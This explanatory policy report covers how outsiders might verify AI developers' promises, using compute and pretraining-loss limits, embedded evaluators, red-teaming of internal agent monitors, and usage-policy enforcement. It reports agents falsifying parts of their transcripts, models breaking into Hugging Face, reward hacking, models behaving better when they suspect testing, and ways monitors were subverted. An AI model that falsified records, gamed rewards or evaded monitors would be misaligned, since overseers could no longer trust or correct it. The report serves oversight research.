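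Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses capable models. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, also reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

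"Most" allows exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the news "really bad" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither user had inside information, but Nesov's reading fits Anthropic's wording, and the strongest models are the ones a limit would be meant to catch.

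Legislators could lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on statements by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes its training is more efficient. But with sixfold progress each year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months. Inspectors would also have many more sites to watch, because the smallest run covered would need only 2,900 chips for 100 days.

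Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models long enough for others to understand the new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

If compute is becoming a poor guide to ability, a limit could apply to a result of training. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model, before reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. For each token in a test text, the evaluator notes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over *T* tokens, the loss is

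−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_T) / *T*.

A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity, which expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices, would be 2.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity for pacing, the idea that developers should slow down until safety work catches up. Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His post of 22 November also published the losses of OpenAI's own models since GPT-3.5.

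The measure sums up broad ability in one number, and it keeps changing after models have reached the top scores on ordinary tests. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test for. Its main advantage is that developers can calculate it before reinforcement learning begins, while they can still decide not to continue. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be.

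OpenAI's figures also show how soon a limit might start to constrain training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, published by METR) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Gains in general ability did not speed up by the same factor, according to 机器之心's summary. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability, so it is hard to know where to set the limit.

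### Kaplan's objections and his alternative

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December, and his main objections concern what happens when loss becomes a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reproduces his comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
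|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining, so the two men disagree less about the facts than about how much to rely on loss.

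Kaplan also expects developers to find ways to make their loss look worse. They could do this without weakening the finished product by changing how training winds down, giving the model an additional goal, or using test text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so developers would give up almost nothing. To score worse on a test of finished models, a company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about it, and an auditor has a better chance of catching that lie.

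Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or simulated tasks with rewards, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to put a high score ahead of doing the task. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report on the post, the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

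Kaplan supports this objection with automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that models with stronger pretraining respond better to safety training. The evidence is thin, because the models all come from one company and the one with the best score was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better during the audit than it otherwise would. Lower loss also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan concedes this, but thinks that the models used as monitors will improve as well.

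He proposes keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would test unreleased models, and a company would wait some days after training a new model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

This set of measures is harder to game than a single number, but some of the measures are harder to check. An outsider with access can test a finished model's abilities. But to estimate how much AI speeds up research, the outsider needs the company's records of who did what and has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

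### Could an outsider check a reported loss?

Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce its published figures, because the test text comes from the company's own code. Anthropic's figures run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for its strongest internal model in November 2026. The two companies' figures are not comparable, so readers cannot use them to tell which company is ahead.

Reported losses are hard to compare partly because developers divide text into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, a developer that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 800 reports 1.25. Dividing the total by the passage's length in bytes removes this difference. The choice of test text still matters,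 since a model trained mostly on code will do better on code.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble one test text for every company. Scoring 100 million tokens with a 500-billion-parameter model takes about 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of the number used in the training run, and eight chips could do it in about nine hours. The calculation would also suit a trusted execution environment, because the company could supply encrypted weights, the verifier could supply secret text, and the only output would be one signed number.

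Under a limit on loss, the verifier would have to check whether a company had deliberately made its model do badly on the test. The usual worry is that companies will train on the answers to get high scores. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite even though it may be very capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once. To catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

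It may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company could have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it splits up text, and either change could raise its reported loss. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a start, because others could amend the standard as problems appeared. That seems reasonable if someone independent decides what counts as cheating, but Pachocki doesn't name anyone to do this in his post.

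A company could also report the correct loss for one model without disclosing that it has a better one. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for its best released model, and the public learned of the gap only because Anthropic published it. To rule out a hidden model, a verifier needs compute accounting, which is difficult. Ideas are even harder to account for. A company could obey a limit on loss while its researchers kept finding better training methods, then use those methods to catch up quickly once the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict that research too, but it can be done through small experiments that leave few physical traces.

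### What hardware can and cannot prove

If the technology matures, hardware could supply signed evidence of how many operations a training run took, which code and data it used, and how the model scored on an agreed test. Such evidence works best for rules about most of a run. Baker and colleagues say their methods could apply to a rule covering 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily to one covering all of it, because a company could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing.

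No chip can prove why a company wrote a piece of code, whether a safety test was useful, or whether anyone would have delayed a release because of the result. A company could run a worthless test on perfectly secure chips and still get a valid signature for it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also treats it as an open problem to design tests that still work when a developer has trained its model to do badly on them.

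The behavior of training code falls somewhere between these two groups of facts. A signed record of Anthropic's training code would have preserved the error that exposed some of its models' reasoning to the reward function, but someone would still have had to read the code and understand what it did.

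## What can evaluators working inside a company check?

Chip records can't verify four common promises about building AI: to run safety tests honestly, to monitor the AI agents that work for the company's own staff, to keep model weights secure, and not to train a model against its visible reasoning. To check these, an outsider needs the company's cooperation to read its code and records, try out its systems and question its staff. Since March 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found weaknesses in how both companies monitored their agents. They have published much less about the security of weights or training against reasoning.

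### Four levels of access

Anyone who reads a company's public documents can see whether it published a system card and whether its claims agree with one another, but has to take the figures on trust.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators have tested a company's model through an interface that lets their own programs send it requests. They can repeat the company's tests for dangerous capabilities and see whether they get similar results, but they learn almost nothing about how the company trained the model or what its staff do with it.

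In a document review, the company shares internal records and answers questions about them. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in a 2025 pilot, Anthropic provided unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. Reviewers can find gaps in the company's reasoning, but they depend on what the company has recorded or is willing to tell them.

Embedded evaluators have access like an employee's, so they can use internal systems, attend meetings, read incident logs, and compare what they find with what staff tell them. The table shows how much of each promise evaluators can check at each level of access.

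| Access | Honest safety tests | Monitoring of internal agents | Security of weights | No training against reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company reported any tests | Whether it claims to monitor | The stated policy | The promise itself |
| Testing through an interface | Whether outsiders get similar results | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Document review | Methods, detailed results and omissions | The evidence for claimed coverage | Policies and incident reports | Errors the company knows about |
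| Employee-like access | Whether the tests could have found the problem | Whether the monitors work when someone tries to defeat them | Whether the controls resist a trial attack | The reward code and a sample of training records |

### What private documents have revealed

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which set out its evidence and reasoning about the dangers of its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of the report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Readers of the public version could therefore learn whether METR, having seen the missing passages, thought it reasonable to remove them.

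METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample, the questions and their framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

A later review compared a public report with the private one behind it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, which put the central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement matched the central estimate but left readers more certain than the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's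 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Testing the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies use monitors, often AI models themselves, to review what their internal agents do and flag anything suspicious. Evaluators have to attack a monitor to find out how well it works, because a document can only describe it.

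METR first did this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since fixed, and judged that none severely undermined the main claims in the risk report on Opus 4.6. Charnock and colleagues quote METR's comment that one flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an evaluator outside the company would probably have missed it.

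*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) is a longer account, covering three weeks at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Rein and Kaufman, staff of METR and Redwood Research, wanted to know what share of its agents' work OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert the monitors. They had access to OpenAI's internal code, the monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

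They found gaps on both counts and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. One gap was that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. Misbehaviour that goes unnoticed in training can become part of the finished model.

According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI had earlier reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. But the monitors that read chains of thought did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Because a coverage figure can be correct for the traffic it covers and still leave out the most dangerous work, evaluators inside the company can ask which traffic the total includes.

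Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but that METR had not evaluated this claim. A week after METR published its findings, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a layered system in which probes read the model's internal activity, AI reviewers and investigating agents examine suspicious cases, and people respond to the serious ones. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The public therefore has outside evidence about the system as it stood in July but must rely on OpenAI's own account of the repairs.

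Charnock and colleagues favour keeping evaluators inside a company continuously because companies keep changing their models, tools and monitors, so a three-week examination soon goes out of date. A permanent team could also test whether a fix worked.

Evaluators need time and good records as well as access. METR and Redwood Research separately investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They planned two days on site but needed six, and they used about $400,000 of computing credits on AI-assisted analysis. They could not question the model involved, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified some of the record.

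### Could the safety test have found the problem?

A company can run a safety test honestly and still get a misleading result. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic model called "Hacker-Opus", which had a strong tendency to seek rewards. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model, but it readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who only confirmed that Anthropic had run its tests and reported them accurately would have missed the danger. An evaluator with employee-like access could read the test transcripts, look for situations the tests left out, and write new tests for them.

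Embedded evaluators could also examine snapshots of a model from different points in its training. Some bad behaviour appears partway through training and then becomes hard to see, because the model learns to describe it innocently or stops writing it down. During one stage of reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell when such a habit began or which training tasks encouraged it.

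Embedded evaluators have largely not tested the security of model weights. Charnock and colleagues list it as a possible extension of their scheme, and know of no embedded assessment even of the related controls that confine internal agents. Evaluators could check who has access to the weights and try to steal a harmless dummy file stored in the same way. A successful theft would show that the protection was inadequate, but a failed attempt would not rule out theft by someone better equipped.

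### Did the company train against the model's reasoning?

Companies benefit from keeping a model's reasoning honest because their monitors read it. In METR research that Charnock and colleagues cite, access to an agent's reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. Training against the reasoning could remove much of that gain.

The best-documented breach of this promise was accidental. A configuration error exposed a model's reasoning to Anthropic's reward function in 8% of training episodes, and the public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it. Charnock and colleagues cite a second paper on mistakes of this type, so the problem may not be limited to this one error. Until outsiders can inspect training, the public will hear of such errors only if the company notices and reports them.

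An embedded evaluator could find an error of that size without reading much. If 8% of training episodes are affected, a random sample of 36 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of catching an error that affects one episode in a thousand, the evaluator would need a sample of about 3,000, which a program could search. The evaluator would also need records of exactly what the reward function received in each episode, and would need to know what to look for. Anthropic's own engineers had these records and overlooked the problem for a long time, so the main benefit would come from giving someone the specific job of looking.

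### Who works inside Anthropic, and on what terms

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and giving them "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised evaluators employee-like access too.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a large consultancy whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation.

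On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as an evaluator, and said that Anthropic was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members. METR may publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories.

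*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the commitment as voluntary and unilateral, so Anthropic could presumably end it, subject to its agreements with the evaluators. Amodei wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators, and Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

Redactions limited what METR could publish from its first large study on these terms. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment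 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that this evidence had been redacted and describe some of it in general terms, so readers know that they can't check the conclusion.

### The companies' case for limiting access

Anthropic said it made those redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The argument is reasonable here, since the best evidence of how a company speeds up its research is also what a rival would most like to have. Some details could also help attackers. An evaluator working on site may also overhear things unrelated to the assessment.

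Hackers also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site reduces this risk, because evaluators can use company computers and leave sensitive material where it is.

Companies also worry about lawsuits. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. An AI company that invites evaluators in could create similar evidence against itself, which a rival could avoid by refusing them. The staff time required is a weaker objection, since much of the work resembles taking on a new employee.

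Charnock and colleagues would let the company redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and would have the evaluator state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They argue that, under strict enough terms, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be free to join one immediately.

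### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses?

Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Under Anthropic's October criteria, an evaluator should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company it evaluates. Accenture is large enough that it may not need Anthropic's money, but its heavy use of Claude Code makes its operational independence harder to defend. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither is available yet.

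METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not depend financially on any one company's goodwill. It still needs a company's permission to work inside it. Charnock and colleagues note that some agreements could let a company withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the public would then see mostly the favourable reports.

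Anthropic has compared its arrangement with that of resident bank examiners. American regulators keep permanent teams at banks with more than $500 billion in assets and at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. These examiners and inspectors work for the government, so the bank or plant cannot choose or remove them. Anthropic's evaluators have comparable access, but they lack the same authority because Anthropic chose them.

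Financial audit is a closer match, because the audited company also pays its auditor. But auditors follow established standards, and American law stops senior audit staff from moving straight into senior finance jobs at a client. Embedded AI evaluators have no agreed standards for what they may see or how they should report it. The companies that signed the September accord pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Stan reports that they later agreed with the administration to hire an auditor by 31 December.

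They will find few qualified candidates. METR took part in every inside examination of monitoring described here, and it also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, so a blind spot at METR could affect much of what the public knows about both companies. The most demanding work, such as judging whether today's safety training will still work on stronger models, requires senior alignment researchers, whom AI companies also want to hire.

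### What staff can add

Evaluators can check the company's official account by talking to employees. Someone who runs a monitor may know that colleagues routinely ignore its warnings, even if the written procedure requires a review. Charnock and colleagues expect some staff to tell an on-site evaluator about concerns they have never raised with management. Others may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluator can't see.

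A whistleblower can reveal more than an interviewee, because the company does not control the questions or choose whom the evaluator meets. Whistleblowers are therefore especially useful for catching deliberate breaches. If managers ordered engineers to reward tidy reasoning, or rewrote a test after a bad result, at least a few people would know. They would take a personal risk by speaking, so how many do depends partly on their legal protection. An evaluator could check the allegation against the company's records, since a single employee may misunderstand what happened or hold a grudge.

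Staff are less reliable as a source of estimates. METR criticized Anthropic's survey partly because METR had found it hard, in earlier research, to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys. An engineer can say with some authority whether a monitor was switched off last week, but may be badly wrong about how much faster AI has made the company's research. Staff also could not have blown the whistle on Anthropic's reward error while nobody at the company knew about it.

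## How can outsiders check how a model is used?

Checking a promise about use means checking both whether the company enforces its usage policy and whether a given customer obeys it. Outsiders can test enforcement to some extent by sending forbidden requests to the public model. They can rarely check whether a customer obeys the policy, because the company or the customer holds the relevant records. In the best-documented case, which concerned Microsoft and the Israeli military, even the company found no evidence of a problem until journalists published leaked documents.

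### Testing enforcement from outside

A tester needs only an ordinary account and a list of requests that the usage policy forbids. If the tester sends the same requests every month and the model starts to answer more of them, the company has probably loosened its filters or retrained the model. The tester can't tell which, and the company may close the account for sending forbidden requests.

A test covers only the service the tester can reach. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models to provide feedback. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody at Anthropic received any alerts. Testing the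 public version of Claude would not have revealed the failure.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately attacking the model as a test. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is fairly reassuring about the contractors, although it depends on Sonnet 5's ability to recognise dangerous biology. Anthropic was less reassured about its own controls, and said the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps existed elsewhere.

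### From the identity check to the ban

Enforcement can begin before a customer sends anything. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company asks for identification in a few situations, such as when someone tries to use certain capabilities. An individual shows a physical government document to a phone camera and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images.

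Once the customer is using the model, automated classifiers scan requests and answers. Some look for known material. For example, Anthropic compares the digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture with those of child abuse images that investigators have already identified. These matches accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. This kind of matching can't detect help with a weapon, so classifiers have to classify conversations by their meaning, which leads to more mistakes.

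The company then reviews the accounts its systems have flagged, and can warn the user or suspend or close the account. Users can appeal a ban. Anthropic publishes the totals every six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
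| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic was evidently enforcing some of its rules much more strictly, and probably banning more innocent users as it did so. The totals don't show which rules, because they combine breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on where Claude is available. They also count accounts rather than people, and one reseller may open thousands of accounts. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether dangerous use rose, fell or went unnoticed.

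Threat reports give the detail that the totals lack. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much speed, scale and depth AI added to each operation. According to WDBO (2026), the offenders included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists, and some unnamed users attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. The report is good evidence that Anthropic catches some serious misuse, but Anthropic chooses which cases to include and can only describe the ones it found.

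### Why most alerts are false

Serious misuse is rare, which makes it hard to find even with a good filter. Suppose, for illustration, that people hold 100 million conversations with a model each day, and that 100 of them are seriously harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce 90 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones each day.

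In general, if a share *h* of conversations is harmful, the filter catches a share *c* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alerts that are true is

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Here that is about one in 1,100. If each alert took five minutes to read, the company would need more than a thousand people working eight-hour days to read them all. For half the alerts to be true, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 1.1 million harmless conversations.

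Companies can reduce the number of alerts by running a slower, more careful filter over them. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, reviewers are left with 81 true alerts among roughly 1,100, or about one in 13, which a small team could handle. However, the company would then miss 19 harmful conversations a day instead of 10. The gain also shrinks if the two filters tend to make the same mistakes. Looking at whole accounts helps too, because someone working on a weapon will probably ask more than one suspicious question, although a virologist doing legitimate research probably will too.

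By the same arithmetic, an outside auditor sampling at random would have to read about 30 million unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten that the first filter missed. It takes far less work to plant harmful test requests in ordinary traffic and count how many the filter catches. But this only measures how well the filter handles requests the auditor thought of, and an attacker may use different ones.

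### Customers the provider cannot see

A provider can agree not to store what a customer sends. Anthropic uses such "zero data retention" settings, where available, for outside organisations that test its models. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can review past requests to look for a pattern or investigate a complaint. This makes sense for a tester with confidential questions about weapons, but it would also suit a customer who wants to hide what they are doing.

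Use is even harder to see when customers run software on their own machines. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its products on their own servers, or what the Israeli government does on clouds that other companies supply. A classified military network is closed to outsiders by design. Unless the contract gives the developer some way to inspect use on that network, the developer must rely mostly on the customer's word that it is obeying a limit like the one Anthropic defended in its dispute with the Pentagon.

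The developer of an open-weight model has no record of its use, so even an honest developer has nothing to show an auditor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes monitoring every copy of a model as difficult, because it requires knowing where all the copies run. Its most promising suggestion is to secure the weights inside a data centre and monitor that data centre closely. This is no longer possible once the developer publishes the weights. Outsiders can examine a published model for dangerous abilities more freely than a closed one, but this doesn't show them how people are using it.

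### The trade in resold access

Resellers pose as ordinary customers, which hides the real users from the provider. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but a grey market supplies it. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes "transfer stations" that buy access abroad and resell it to users in the country. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab investigated this trade in 2026. Tom's Hardware's summary of her findings, *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*, reports that the sellers advertise openly on sites such as GitHub and Taobao and charge as little as a tenth of the official price. They can charge so little because they use stolen credentials, secretly substitute cheaper models, and sell their customers' prompts and the answers as training data.

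Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that such networks spread their traffic over many accounts and several cloud platforms. If a network divided a million requests a day evenly among 20,000 accounts, each would make 50, which looks like one person's ordinary daily use. Closing one account achieves little, and Okta's *Free tokens for sale* found that some sellers offer customer support to buyers whose accounts have stopped working.

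Providers can sometimes recognise a network of accounts even when each account looks innocent. Anthropic says it detected a campaign by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, to train a model on Claude's answers while the campaign was still under way. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, and thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together like that. But this operation was very large and had a single purpose. A person who buys a few dollars' worth of resold access to ask about a pathogen is harder to spot, because they are mixed in with everyone else using the same accounts, many of whom are probably software developers who simply want Claude.

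### Restricting the models with the strongest cyber abilities

Anthropic's first safeguard for its models most useful to hackers is to limit who can use them. Anthropic says that under Project Glasswing it gave launch partners Mythos Preview for defensive security work, then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A company with a few dozen known customers can examine each one closely, and doesn't have to find serious misuse among 100 million conversations.

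An outsider can see that the general public has no access to such a model, but it is much harder to tell whether every other route to it is closed. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic about contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web reports that they could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, with no filters blocking dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but had not detected it on its own.

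Approved partners also use some models before release. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that, after Anthropic's models caused security incidents in other organisations' test environments, the company asked everyone testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These requests are sensible, but they mean that the public now relies on partners' promises to Anthropic, which outsiders are even less able to check than Anthropic's own promises.

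### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The fullest account of a customer breaking a provider's rules concerns cloud storage and AI services rather than a frontier model, but the problem of finding out what the customer was doing is the same. The customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which is similar in function to the American National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for giving the unit a separate area on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit had stored the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects on its own servers. With Azure it could store the calls of millions of people.

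Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. According to SecurityWeek, the Associated Press had reported by early 2025 that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, and that the Israeli military used Azure to compile material from mass surveillance. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding, which included interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents. In May, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms.

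On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on leaked Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian. The documents suggested that the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands by July, enough for roughly 200 million hours of audio. They did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. The journalists learned from the interviews what the unit was storing and what it was for. Three intelligence officers said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

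Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. Nine days after publication, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, to investigate the new allegations.

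The investigators did not open the customer's files. Smith told staff on 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that they had worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services, and they supported parts of the Guardian's account. But the amount of storage used doesn't show whether the files are phone calls or payroll backups. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms. This is a practical way round the problem, because a customer with an innocent explanation can give it without the provider having to read the customer's files.

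Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions held by one unit of the ministry, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but the press identified it as Unit 8200. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that many other agreements, such as Windows and Office licences, also stayed in force.

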